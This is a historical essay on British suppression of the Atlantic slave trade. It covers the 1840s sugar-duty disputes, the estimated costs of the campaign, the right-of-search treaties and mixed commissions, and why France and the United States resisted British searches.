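British consumers, unlike the planters, stood to gain from lower duties on foreign sugar. Cuban and Brazilian sugar was cheap partly because slaves grew it, but the duties kept it out of consumers' reach. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to lower them. Most committed abolitionists objected that Britain would be paying Cuba and Brazil to import more slaves. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took the abolitionists' side, 33 Whig MPs deserted, and the government fell. The planters kept their tariff because abolitionists had defended it.

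Peel later reduced the duty on foreign sugar grown by free workers. In 1844 the duty was 34 shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds), compared with 24 shillings for British colonial sugar, and slave-grown sugar was still excluded. The Whigs returned to office in 1846, admitted slave-grown sugar and began to equalize the duties. An Act of 1848 slowed this change after severe distress in the West Indies. Consumption in Britain rose from 206,000 tons in 1844 to 310,000 in 1849. Kaufmann and Pape consider 1846 the one occasion after the mid-1830s when an opposing mass movement defeated the abolitionists.

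The free traders did not see themselves as supporters of slavery. In *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain*, Huzzey (2010) interprets the dispute as one between two kinds of anti-slavery belief. Some people thought slavery was inefficient as well as immoral, so free workers would win in an open market, while others thought slavery could be profitable and that its punishment would come from outside the market. Someone who held the first belief could buy Brazilian sugar and still expect slavery to fail. Huzzey finds that as the West Indies declined, confidence that free labour would win in the market gave way to the idea that Providence punished slavery.

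### The attempt to restore protection in 1850

On 31 May 1850 the member for South Essex asked the Commons to declare it "unjust and impolitic" to expose colonial sugar grown by free labour to unrestricted competition from slave-trading countries. Hansard's *Sugar Duties* shows that the motion failed by 275 votes to 234. The Kingston Committee had written months earlier that nobody dared to ask for protection.

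The mover said he was acting more for humanity than for the colonies. He reported that Cuba's sugar exports had grown from 145,000 tons in 1840 to 270,000 in 1850, and that its planters had moved 38,000 slaves from coffee to sugar. He also thought Britain had lost influence abroad because foreigners could now accuse it of abetting the slave trade to save a penny a pound on sugar.

The member for Westbury answered for the government with production figures. He compared the three years before the Act of 1846 with the three years after it, leaving out 1845 for Cuba because of a hurricane. Average output had risen by 20% in Cuba and Puerto Rico, by 11% in Brazil, and by about 17% in the British West Indies, from 127,000 tons to 148,000. The price of Havana sugar had fallen slightly, so he denied that the British market had encouraged foreign planters to expand.

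His figures are good evidence that the British colonies had survived the change, but poor evidence that it didn't boost the slave trade, since the Havana price might have fallen further without British buyers. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the new duties greatly increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba, and that this largely explains why exports of captives from West Africa passed 78,000 a year in the late 1840s. If they are right, British consumers were helping to finance the slave trade while the Royal Navy was trying to stop it.

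MPs also disagreed about whether foreign slavery had ruined the planters. One described an estate in British Guiana that had sold for £80,000 or £100,000 under slavery and for about £2,000 in the late 1840s. The member for Westbury blamed debt and bad management, and cited an owner who had cut his annual costs from £9,000 to £6,000 by introducing ordinary farm tools. Another minister, evidently Palmerston, noted that Britain had imported eleven times as much free-grown as slave-grown sugar in 1849. He thought the West Indian planters were losing mainly to free-grown sugar from elsewhere, which a ban on foreign slave trading would not affect.

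### Protection or enforcement

Some of the planters' defenders in the debate had little faith in enforcement. Edward Stanley, in his first Commons speech, didn't believe that any naval force could stop the slave trade, since one successful voyage paid for five failures. He asked for a protective duty as the rest of the compensation Britain owed for emancipation.

Joseph Hume, a free trader, wanted the government to let planters bring in African workers. He was willing to buy captives on the African coast and bind them as apprentices for two to four years. A former governor of Sierra Leone replied that African rulers would go to war to capture apprentices just as they did to capture slaves. Hume's plan would have relaxed Britain's own limit by calling bought captives apprentices, so it was closer to repeal than to enforcement.

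The voting records also support this. Huzzey traced 331 MPs who voted both on this motion and, in March, on whether to keep using the navy to coerce slavers.

| | For naval coercion | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| For protecting colonial sugar | 45 | 87 |
| For free trade in sugar | 155 | 44 |

About two-thirds of the MPs who wanted to protect the planters opposed the naval campaign, and more than three-quarters of the free traders supported it. Party loyalty explains some of this, because the government favoured both free trade and the naval campaign. Even so, one would expect the opposite pattern if the planters' allies in Parliament had been the main force behind enforcement.

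Palmerston offered a different economic reason for suppression. He told the Commons that Africa could supply cotton, palm oil, coffee, ivory and gold in exchange for British goods, and that the slave trade was obstructing this commerce. Cotton mattered most, because British mills depended on an American supply that he thought precarious. Kaufmann and Pape find that the hoped-for growth in African trade did not occur, but the hope could still have motivated the government. This motive depended only partly on the 1807 ban, which had removed the British slave merchants who would have opposed suppression. British industry would have wanted African markets and cotton even without the ban.

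### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape wanted to explain why a state would pay a high price for a moral aim abroad, and they chose Britain because they know of no more expensive case in modern history. They estimate Britain's average yearly loss from 1808 to 1867 as a share of national income.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Loss of the slave trade and of sales to slave traders | 0.55% |
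| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24% |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue forgone | 0.08% |
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols against the slave trade | 0.05% |
| Total as printed | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have counted that loss as part of another item. Either total is large compared with the untied development aid that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996, which averaged 0.23% of national product and reached about 0.81% in Norway, the most generous. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it damaged relations with France and the United States, where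 many suspected that Britain's real aim was control of the seas.

Most of the cost, however, came from giving up the slave trade and freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies, which would have been expensive even if Britain had left foreigners alone. The campaign against foreign slavers directly accounts for only 0.05% a year, less than 3% of the total. In financial terms, then, Britain met the conditions of the five-link claim, because it lost a lot by acting alone and had a cheap way to press others to follow.

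But ending other countries' slave trades could have recovered only part of Britain's loss. Britain would not regain its own slave-trading profits whatever other countries did. Forcing Cuba and Brazil to stop might have helped British planters compete, and so revived exports to the West Indies and the business of shipping their sugar. Those two items come to 0.77% of national income, the most that enforcement could plausibly have recovered.

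### Was Britain exporting the cost of its own ban?

Kaufmann and Pape ask whether Britain attacked the foreign slave trade to make competitors share the burden of its own moral action, and conclude that it did not. Heavy British pressure began only in the late 1830s. By then, they argue, cutting off the supply of slaves to Cuba and Brazil would mainly have raised the price of tropical produce, which most people in Britain would have disliked. The West Indian planters were almost the only group that stood to gain much, and they no longer had any political influence. Britain might also have become richer relative to Cuba and Brazil, but Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that British leaders worried about such weak competitors.

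The point about prices is more convincing for the years after 1846. While the tariff kept Cuban and Brazilian sugar out of Britain, a rise in its price would have made little difference to British shoppers. Once Britain admitted that sugar, every success against the slave trade could raise the price they paid. The equal duties therefore gave planters a stronger reason to want the ban on the trade enforced, and consumers a stronger reason to oppose enforcement.

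Kaufmann and Pape also mainly ask whether suppression served Britain as a whole. The five-link claim requires only one group with enough at stake and enough power to move the government. The footnote about the West India interest concedes that a group with such a stake existed, so the remaining question is how much power it had.

Their own explanation rests on the Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Dissenters connected slavery with the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which also restricted Dissenters' rights, and many feared that God would punish England for tolerating it. Some knew that abolition would cost them money. Sheffield's cutlers, 769 of them, petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

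After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither party could safely offend Dissenters. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which ordinary politicians adopted the abolitionists' programme to stay in power, although the abolitionists had no votes to trade on other issues.

Like self-interested enforcers, these believers thought that slavery abroad could harm England. The abolitionist Russell Lant Carpenter wrote in 1851 that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us". But the fear of corruption and divine punishment had also inspired the campaign for Britain's own ban, so this motive is a selection effect rather than an effect of the ban.

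### Whether the planters were already in decline

All these estimates assume that the slave trade was still worth something to Britain in 1807. Eric Williams disputed this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). In Martinez's summary, Williams argued that the West Indian plantations were already declining when Britain abolished the trade, and that the industrial capitalists coming to dominate British politics pushed for abolition to advance their own interests. If Williams was right, Britain gave up little in 1807, and the chain breaks at its second link, before it reaches the third.

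Kaufmann and Pape regard this "decline thesis" as discredited, relying on Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) and David Eltis's *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987), among other works. West Indian and other colonial sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805, and Britain's shares of the slave trade and of the world's sugar were still rising. Trade with the British West Indies peaked at 21% of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, so on these figures the decline came after the ban.

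Eltis also concluded, from a detailed study of the economic data, that the market for African slaves was "suppressed" and would not have died out by itself later in the century. Foreign slave trading therefore remained a threat to British planters for decades.

Martinez notes that later historians still accepted some connection between the growth of capitalism and abolition. The conflict of interests that Williams described is easier to see in 1846 than in 1807. By 1846 free traders could remove the tariff that protected the planters, and the manufacturers among them had an interest in cheap food and open markets. Yet most of the free traders Huzzey traced also voted to continue the naval campaign against the foreign slave trade, although ending that trade would have raised the price of the sugar they had just let in.

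### How much the planters explain, decade by decade

From 1808 to 1814 Britain was at war with almost every other slave-trading nation and, as Kaufmann and Pape point out, would have attacked their ships anyway. The war is enough to explain the seizures, even if planters welcomed them.

The planters' influence is most plausible between 1814 and the early 1830s. Estimates of their reliable votes in the Commons run from 20 to 36 in the years up to 1807, and from 35 to 56 in the mid-1820s. They had grown stronger just as foreign competitors were expanding, and Britain signed its first right-of-search treaties in these years. But a petition campaign organised by abolitionists forced the government to take up the cause at the peace negotiations of 1814. The planters also had a more urgent fight at home, where the same abolitionists were trying to free the planters' slaves.

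By 1833 the planters' reliable votes had fallen to between 12 and 19. Britain's most aggressive measures against Portugal, Brazil and Cuba came later, when Dissenters held the balance between the parties. The planters could not stop emancipation in 1833 or keep their tariff in 1846, so they are unlikely to have been directing the navy. They had the strongest reason to want enforcement after 1846, but their power to obtain it was by then at its lowest.

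British planters may have mattered more because they stopped opposing the abolitionists than because they supported enforcement. Before 1807, the West India interest had helped to block abolition bills for more than a decade. Once British planters could no longer buy captives themselves, they had no reason to defend anyone else's right to do so, and abolitionists could press for action abroad without the planters' opposition. The ban turned its strongest opponents into supporters of enforcement, but the abolitionists supplied most of the pressure and prevented the planters from seeking repeal instead.

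## How the right-of-search treaties and mixed commissions worked

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could stop other countries' slave ships without their governments' consent. International custom allowed a country at war to search neutral merchant ships for contraband bound for the enemy or for signs that they were running a blockade. The Royal Navy also used this power to look for captives. It took the slave ships it caught to vice admiralty courts, the British colonial courts that decided whether a captor could keep a ship.

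### From the *Amedie* to *Le Louis*

In 1808 a British warship captured the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 captives from Africa to Cuba. The court in Tortola condemned the ship, meaning that the owner forfeited it, and the appeal court in London upheld the decision in 1810. As Martinez explains, the London judges accepted that Britain could not legislate for other countries. But Parliament had declared the slave trade contrary to justice and humanity, so the judges presumed it unlawful unless the owner could prove that his own country's law allowed it. American law did not allow it, so the captives went free and the captor received the ship as a prize.

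Britain's own ban, the 1807 Act, was thus part of the legal case against foreign slave traders. A British court could hardly have presumed that an American was acting unlawfully by buying captives while British merchants could still do so lawfully. This effect of the Act was unrelated to lost profits.

The British navy's wartime power to search foreign ships ended with the war. The navy at first kept seizing foreign slave ships anyway, but in July 1816 the government acknowledged that peacetime searches were illegal. On 9 February 1818, a speaker in the Commons, quoted in Hansard, said the loss of this power made illegal slave trading "infinitely more easy in peace than during war".

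The courts considered the question in the case of *Le Louis*, a French ship captured four months before that admission. According to the High Court of Admiralty law report, the ship left Martinique in January 1816 and had bargained for twelve captives on the West African coast when a British cutter seized it in March. The prosecution alleged that the French crew killed eight British sailors and wounded twelve. A court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and the case went to London on appeal.

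Relying on the *Amedie* case, the Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the slave trade, so the owners had to prove that French law still permitted it. They pointed to the irons on board, the special decks and the large stores of water and beans. They also argued that claimants with blood on their hands did not deserve a court's help. The owners' lawyer, Stephen Lushington, answered that the blood was on the captors' hands, since they had attacked. His reply appears in Securing Europe's *The 'melancholy transaction'. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*, an article from a research project at Utrecht University.

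The judge, Sir William Scott, condemned the slave trade while reading his judgment, but on 15 December 1817 he ordered the ship's return. He held that in peacetime a warship could search a foreign merchant ship only for piracy or under a treaty. He reasoned that slave trading was not piracy, because slavers did not attack everyone they met and spread general alarm. The 1815 treaty in which France gave up the trade contained no provision for searches. If the crew had broken French law, France would have to punish them. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman, 2006) notes that textbooks still cite the case for the principle that states may not interfere with foreign ships on the high seas.

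Britain began signing treaties with individual countries before the ruling, although *Securing Europe* presents the ruling as the reason it turned to them. Portugal signed on 28 July 1817, and its convention came into force on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Convention between His Britannic Majesty and His Most Faithful Majesty*. Spain signed in September. The government had anticipated the problem, and the ruling confirmed that treaties were its only lawful way to search foreign slavers in peacetime.

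### Petitions, payments and the Vienna declaration

Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary who had to obtain these treaties, did not believe in them. He had opposed the 1807 ban and thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations. "Morals were never well taught by the sword," he wrote privately. After mass petitions in 1814 against Castlereagh's concession to the French slave trade, the Duke of Wellington remarked on the "frenzy" in London, where people seemed to think the issue worth a war. This moral pressure led Castlereagh and the prime minister to tell their negotiators to try again with France, Spain and Portugal.

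Wellington asked France for an immediate ban on the slave trade and a mutual right of search. Castlereagh suggested softening the search request by letting each country's own courts try its captured ships. The French negotiator replied that his public did not feel as strongly as Britain's. Castlereagh then authorised an offer of cash or an island in the West Indies, which France also refused. Napoleon finally imposed the ban after returning from exile in March 1815, apparently hoping to win British support. After his defeat the restored king kept the ban, but France never accepted the mixed commissions.

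Spain's minister said the colonies could not survive without the slave trade. Britain offered a loan of 10 million Spanish dollars in return for immediate abolition, but Spain declined, though it was short of money. A month later, Spain proposed to stop the trade everywhere except in a zone reaching ten degrees north from the equator. Britain rejected this as too little. In 1817 Britain settled for a treaty that banned Spanish slave trading north of the equator at once and everywhere else from 30 May 1820, and it paid Spain £400,000.

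Portugal depended on Britain for money and military support, and was easier to persuade. In January 1815 it gave up the slave trade north of the equator. In return, Britain promised £300,000 and cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan. The concession did not affect most Portuguese slavers, which were bound for Brazil, south of the equator. Britain had still not paid the £300,000 in 1817, when it promised the money again, with interest, in the convention that created the right of search. The Netherlands, which had banned its slave trade in 1814, signed a similar treaty in May 1818 with little persuasion.

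The payments were far less than Spain and Portugal stood to lose from real abolition, and they were partly compensation for ships that Britain had seized during the war. A writer in *The Times* asked why England should pay Spain for "an act of humanity and justice". The money was of some further use to British diplomats, who for years afterwards reminded both governments that they had been paid in advance.

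Britain also tried to get a single agreement from all the European powers at the Congress of Vienna. Russia, Austria and Prussia supported it, but they had no significant maritime empires, so they had little to give up. France, Spain and Portugal resisted. The declaration of 8 February 1815 called the slave trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality", but it let each state choose its own date for abolition, taking into account the interests, habits and "even the prejudices" of its subjects. It contained no means of enforcement, and Martinez classes it as soft law at best and "cheap talk" at worst.

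The discussions at Vienna produced the idea of a permanent international body to deal with the slave trade. Diplomats already had a model for a court with members from two countries, because Britain and the United States had agreed in 1794 to settle claims from the American Revolutionary War through a joint commission. Such commissions had dealt only with past disputes, while the new ones would try ships captured in the future. When Castlereagh consulted officials in Sierra Leone, they advised that foreigners would object less if a captured ship went before its own country's courts or a specially created tribunal. In 1818 Russia went much further and proposed an international institution with its own navy, which Britain thought too complicated to work.

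### A capture under the Spanish treaty

In 1821, after Spain's complete ban on the slave trade had taken effect, a British warship could search a Spanish merchant ship off West Africa under Article 9 of the treaty between the two countries, printed in Hansard. The article allowed warships of either navy to visit merchant ships of both nations, but only if they carried special instructions for the purpose and the commander had reasonable grounds to suspect that there were slaves on board. An officer of suitable rank had to lead the search and conduct it "in the most mild manner". The Dutch treaty, in pdavis.nl's *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, was stricter. It ruled out searches in the Mediterranean and in European waters, limited each navy to twelve searching ships unless the other side consented to more, and required each government to tell the other the names of its searching ships.

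If the officer found captives, the commander could detain the ship. A junior officer and a few sailors then took it to a port where a mixed commission sat. For a Spanish ship, this was Freetown in Sierra Leone or Havana in Cuba. The captives usually stayed on board. Smallpox and dysentery were common, and some people nearly always died between the capture and the judgment. Between 2 and 31 people died on each of ten Portuguese ships that reached Freetown in the second half of 1838.

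Each government appointed one judge and one arbitrator to the commission, and the government of the port supplied a registrar. The Portuguese convention used the same arrangement, and pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* confirms that its commissions also decided cases without appeal. The captor handed over the ship's papers with a sworn account of the capture. The registrar put a standard list of questions to witnesses from both ships about the owners, the route and any missing documents. The judges generally worked from the written answers and heard arguments from a representative of each side. They were supposed to finish within twenty days, but took from a few days to several months.

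If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. A Spanish judge and arbitrator who voted to acquit every ship could therefore have saved only about half of them. In the later Anglo-Brazilian commission at Freetown, British judges decided 81 of the 109 cases alone because the Brazilian seat was empty. Tropical disease killed many commissioners, and Britain replaced its own much faster than other governments did. The two judges agreed in 18 of the other 28 cases. In the remaining ten, the arbitrator always sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw settled the result.

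None of these judges was independent in the modern sense. The Foreign Office told the British judges when it thought they had misread the law, and once ordered them to write in black ink. The foreign judges also took instructions from their governments, and some of the later Spanish judges in Havana owned large slave plantations. Even so, the British judges often praised their colleagues, and Brazil removed one of its judges after Britain complained that he was associating with slave traders.

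The commission auctioned the ships it condemned. The two governments divided the proceeds, and British captors received a large part as prize money. The commander of one successful ship earned £2,628 between 1839 and 1843. Prize money gave naval officers a selfish reason to enforce the ban, unrelated to competition from foreign planters. Slave traders sometimes bought the condemned ships back, so in later years the authorities broke some of them up.

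The commission could not punish the crew. Some crew members went home for trial, but many went free in port. In 1841 the commissioners at Freetown complained that these men were joining the crews of other slave ships. Later agreements let the commissions hold crew members until their own governments could collect them.

The captives received certificates of freedom, and a clerk entered their names, ages and identifying marks in a register. How free they were in practice depended on the port. At Freetown they joined a large population of free Africans in a British colony. In Havana the authorities hired them out in repeated apprenticeships that left them, in the words of the foreign secretary Lord Palmerston, "virtually slaves". One woman whom the Havana commission had freed was later held on a sugar plantation, and had to hide her daughter to prevent her sale. Mother and daughter both got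 their certificates after the British consul intervened. Britain eventually arranged to move freed people to its own colonies, which led to accusations that its real motive was to obtain their labour.

If the judges found that the navy had seized a ship wrongly, they gave it back with the captives still on board. They could also order the captor to compensate the owner.

### The equator, the empty hold and the flag

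A British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives aboard and took it to Rio de Janeiro, where the commission refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. A prize crew then sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. In 1834 the judges there released the ship because it had been captured south of the equator, where Portugal's treaty did not forbid the trade. The captives then faced a third Atlantic crossing. Joseph Denman, the young lieutenant in charge of the prize crew, spent four months on board and became a committed campaigner for suppressing the slave trade. Palmerston later told the judges that they had been wrong, because the owner lived in Rio and a merchant's nationality followed his place of residence.

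A second gap came from the rule that captives had to be aboard at the time of the search. A slaver could wait on the African coast with an empty hold and load when no warship was near. Britain first obtained additional articles covering ships that had carried captives earlier in the same voyage. Spain signed these on 10 December 1822, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory and Additional Articles to the Treaty concluded at Madrid*, and Portugal followed in March 1823. Judges could then consider witness testimony and even the smell of a ship that had recently held hundreds of people.

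The larger change was the equipment clause, which allowed a commission to condemn a ship that was fitted out for slaving but had not yet taken anyone on board. Evidence could include shackles, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew needed. The Dutch agreed readily, but slavers seldom used the Dutch flag. Spain held out until 1835 and Portugal until 1842. Brazil never ratified an equipment clause, so in 1839 the British judges began to read one into the existing treaty. Their Brazilian colleagues objected, and Martinez thinks they probably had the better legal argument. The outcome of many of these cases depended on whether the British arbitrator was the one drawn by lot.

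| Flag | When the ban covered all waters | When commissions could condemn ships equipped for slaving but not yet loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1820 | 1835 |
| Brazilian | 1830 | 1839, by reinterpretation |
| Portuguese | 1842 | 1842 |

Because of these differences, many slavers carried two sets of papers and raised whichever flag protected them from the warship in sight. After Spain accepted the equipment clause in 1835, fewer slave ships sailed under the Spanish flag and many more under the Portuguese flag. Other causes may have contributed, since the whole trade was growing, but we would expect this pattern from leakage. Each treaty made the remaining flags more valuable to slavers, which gave Britain more reason to seek a treaty with the next country.

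The judges at Freetown closed part of this gap themselves. They looked at who owned a ship and where it traded, and condemned many vessels with Portuguese papers as Spanish. Slavers responded by sailing under no flag. Any warship could board such a ship, but its crew may have been harder to prosecute under their home country's law.

### What the commissions achieved

In all, the commissions heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them in Freetown, 10,000 in Havana and 3,000 in Rio. The table uses Martinez's figures from a database of slave voyages.

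| Seat | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Loanda (Angola) | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Freetown was close to the navy's main patrols and had the support of a British colonial government. In Rio and Havana the local public was hostile, and in Rio someone threatened to murder a man who represented British captors in court. Freetown's condemnation rate was high partly because the evidence in many cases was clear, but also because British judges often sat there without a foreign colleague.

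From 1830 to 1845, an average of 18.8% of known slave voyages ended in a case before a mixed commission. The share was 39% for ships that set out in 1835. Martinez warns that these percentages are probably too high, because the database draws partly on court records and so is more likely to include captured ships. At the average rate that Kaufmann and Pape report, slavers shipped about 1.4 million people from Africa between 1819 and 1845, so the commissions freed only about one in eighteen.

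That comparison leaves out the people slavers never managed to load. The commissions condemned at least 225 ships with no captives on board. At an average of 400 people a ship, those ships could have carried 90,000, though traders may have sent many of those people on other ships. Palmerston estimated around 190,000 over ten years, but he included ships that purely British courts had condemned.

The risk of capture also raised the slavers' costs. Slave prices rose during the years of suppression, and some insurers refused to cover ships seized under the treaties. People who had worked on suppression disagreed about how much difference it made. William Smith, a former judge at Freetown, told Parliament that suppression had failed "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply". Commander Henry Matson, who had served on the west coast of Africa, said he had seen the trade there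 fall a great deal after the Spanish equipment clause. But the trade as a whole grew in the same years, which suggests that some of it had moved elsewhere.

### What the treaties gave Britain that its navy could not

In 1817 the British navy was strong enough to seize Spanish and Portuguese slavers whether or not their governments agreed. After *Le Louis*, however, the owner of a ship seized without a treaty could recover it in a British court. Treaties gave the seizures a legal basis, and they outlasted the unusual influence Britain had over Spain and Portugal at the end of the war. Martinez argues that they let Britain keep seizing those countries' ships twenty years later, when it might not have been willing or able to do so by strength alone.

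The treaties also eased foreign suspicion that Britain really wanted control of the seas, a suspicion that naval action alone could only increase. Foreigners found a right of search easier to accept when it applied to both sides and a foreign judge sat on the bench. This equality was largely formal, since British warships made the vast majority of the captures. Britain could offer it at little risk because it had already banned its own slave trade. Otherwise, every treaty would have exposed British merchants carrying captives to seizure by foreign warships. The 1807 Act thus made enforcement less risky for British shipping, apart from any reason it gave planters to want enforcement.

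A government that signed a treaty also conceded that the slave trade was wrong, which made it hard to defend the slavers openly. When Portugal and then Brazil stopped cooperating, Britain passed the Acts of 1839 and 1845 and justified them as enforcing promises the two countries had already made.

The treaties still depended on the navy. Matson told a parliamentary committee that African chiefs had signed agreements against the slave trade only after British forces destroyed the traders' slave pens and left them no hope of continuing. A member asked what value the treaty had then. "Because you can enforce it," Matson replied. But no treaty gave a British officer authority over ships from a country that had refused to sign, and France and the United States stayed out of the mixed commissions for most of the campaign.

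## Why France and the United States resisted British searches

France and the United States objected to the right of search, Britain's method of suppressing the slave trade. Neither government could easily object to Britain's stated aim, because both had banned the trade by 1815. Many people in both countries believed that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to gain the power to search their ships.

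### The charge against Britain

Critics most often accused Britain of wanting to control the seas. They also claimed that British officers would use searches to spy on French commerce. A speaker in the House of Lords, quoted in Hansard for 5 February 1844, replied that Britain exposed five times as many ships to search as France did. He added that British consuls already gathered better commercial information than any boarding party could.

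Duff Green, an American newspaper editor who defended slavery and was a friend of President John Tyler, made an accusation closer to the five-link claim. *Duff Green's "England and the United States"* (Sioussat, 1930) reprints his essay, which appeared in a Paris newspaper in March 1842. Green thought Britain wanted to sell more manufactured goods and to replace produce from Cuba, Brazil and the United States with produce from India. He wrote that nobody could complain if Britain did this by cutting costs in its own possessions, but that it was instead raising its rivals' costs by attacking slavery and the slave trade. Seven years later, Jamaican planters asked for something close to what Green had described, though they wanted to help the West Indies, not India.

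Britain's record made these charges easy to believe. The navy had already seized foreign slavers under its wartime search powers. Its officers had also taken sailors they claimed were British subjects off American ships and forced them to serve, a practice called impressment. Britain's treatment of American shipping was a main cause of the War of 1812. Americans could also point out that before their Revolution, the British government had overruled colonies that tried to limit slave imports.

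Southerners also suspected British members of the mixed commissions of stirring up unrest in slaveholding colonies. The suspicion had some basis. Martinez notes that David Turnbull, who had a plan for freeing illegally imported slaves, was reportedly involved in free black people's plans for an insurrection while he was consul in Havana.

The evidence for the main charge is weaker. Kaufmann and Pape find that suppression brought Britain no noticeable gain in wealth or power. Its new naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the sea routes to its valuable colonies and markets, and had almost no use except against slavers. But France and the United States could have sincerely believed the charge even if it was mistaken. We can better judge whether each country's objections were sincere by looking at what changed when it finally reached an agreement with Britain.

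### France accepts searches and then refuses them

France refused Britain a right of search until the revolution of 1830 put Louis Philippe on the throne. Britain recognised and supported the new king. On 30 November 1831 his government signed the *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French*, and a supplementary convention followed in 1833. British naval power was as threatening as before, but the new French government needed British friendship.

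The terms dealt with several French fears. Each navy could search the other country's merchant ships only off West Africa from Cape Verde to ten degrees south, around Madagascar, and off parts of Cuba, Puerto Rico and Brazil. A warship needed a warrant from the other government, and captured ships went before their own country's courts. Palmerston told the Commons on 8 July 1845 that an average of 52 French ships had held British warrants since 1840, and 54 British ships had held French ones (Hansard). Some of these ships had already returned home, but the similar numbers suggest a more equal arrangement than Britain had with Spain and Portugal.

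For most of a decade the British and French governments discussed individual cases with little ill feeling, and few slavers used the French flag. From 1838 Britain pressed France to help bring Russia, Prussia and Austria into a joint treaty. The three had little to do with the slave trade, but their signatures would commit all the great powers of Europe to the right of search.

In 1840 Britain and France backed opposite sides in a crisis over Egyptian influence in Syria. The French foreign minister, François Guizot, so resented Palmerston's conduct that he delayed the treaty until Palmerston had left office. The five powers signed on 20 December 1841 and agreed to exchange ratifications on 19 February.

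Neither government expected trouble, but in January speakers in the French Chamber of Deputies attacked the treaty and accused Britain of insincerity. The Chamber adopted a hostile amendment to its address to the king, proposed by a deputy regarded as a government supporter. Guizot could lawfully have ratified the treaty without the Chamber's consent, but he was unwilling to defy the deputies, so he asked Britain for changes.

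The new British foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, admitted that the changes were "of little value" in themselves, but he refused them because accepting them would seem to confirm the accusations behind them. The other four powers ratified the treaty in February, but France did not. In November Guizot abandoned it, arguing that this was the only way to save the conventions of 1831 and 1833.

The older conventions stayed in force for less than three more years. In 1845 Britain and France agreed to suspend them for ten years, after which they would lapse unless both sides revived them. In place of mutual search, each country promised to keep 26 warships off West Africa, and the two could make joint treaties with African rulers against the slave trade.

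### Syria, slave traders and French pride

Palmerston, now in opposition, told the Commons that the outcry in France came from "a conspiracy of slave traders". He cited a report that slavers in Cuba were raising money to have French newspapers abuse Britain. The prime minister, Robert Peel, blamed French anger over Syria. He pointed out that the Chamber had objected unanimously in three successive years, although French subjects no longer carried on the trade.

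The timing supports Peel's explanation. French politicians had put up with searches through most of the 1830s and rebelled only after the humiliation of 1840. The larger search zone in the new treaty may have added to their anger, but the Chamber also turned against the conventions France already observed.

Events after 1845 also count against Palmerston's explanation. France stopped accepting British searches but continued to act against French slavers. It committed to keeping a squadron at sea, which the old conventions had not required, and its negotiator in 1845 was the Duc de Broglie, who had signed those conventions. Slavers could have returned to the French flag once British warships lost the right to search French vessels, but Martinez's figures show that few did.

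Palmerston thought the new system would fail at sea. He argued that a slaver could show British papers to a French cruiser and French papers to a British one, and neither could act against it unless the cruisers sailed "chained together, like the Siamese twins". The agreement also left out Brazil, the West Indies and East Africa. Peel answered that the old search zone had stopped short of the coast where many slavers loaded for Brazil, while the new patrols would go as far as sixteen degrees south. France also reportedly accepted that a warship could board a vessel to check whether it was entitled to its flag, which would have made showing false papers riskier.

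But French concern for lawful commerce was partly self-interested. Jennings (2009), in *French Policy towards Trading with African and Brazilian Slave Merchants, 1840–1853*, finds that French governments condoned their merchants' dealings with slave traders while suppressing direct French slaving. From 1840, French ships carried goods that slave traders needed. Merchants in that business had good reason to complain about British searches, whatever they thought of British motives.

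### The United States bans the trade and refuses a treaty

President Thomas Jefferson signed the American ban on slave imports on 2 March 1807 (*Blind Justice*, 2017). Within about a decade it had stopped most of them. But North and South disagreed over slavery, and the government put little effort into catching American slavers at sea.

The United States had restricted its own slave trade, as Britain had, but did not enforce restrictions on other countries. This was probably in part because American slaveholders lost less when imports stopped. By Green's figures, the enslaved population grew from 1.19 million in 1810 to 2.49 million in 1840, so planters could expand without buying captives from Africa. They had less reason than planters in Jamaica to care whether Cuba was still importing people. They also had reason to distrust Britain, which freed its own slaves in the 1830s and encouraged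 other countries to do the same.

In the treaty that ended the War of 1812, Britain and the United States promised to use their "best endeavours" against the slave trade, but the treaty included no means of enforcement. When Britain proposed a treaty like the ones it had with Spain and Portugal, President James Monroe objected that mixed courts were incompatible with the American constitution. He also said that Americans would find peacetime searches repugnant for any offence except piracy.

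The second objection could be avoided because Congress had declared slave trading to be piracy, punishable by death, in 1820, and any navy could stop a suspected pirate. In 1824 Monroe agreed to a treaty with Britain that would treat slavers as pirates. Each navy could search the other country's ships, but each country would try its own people. The Senate attached conditions, which Britain rejected.

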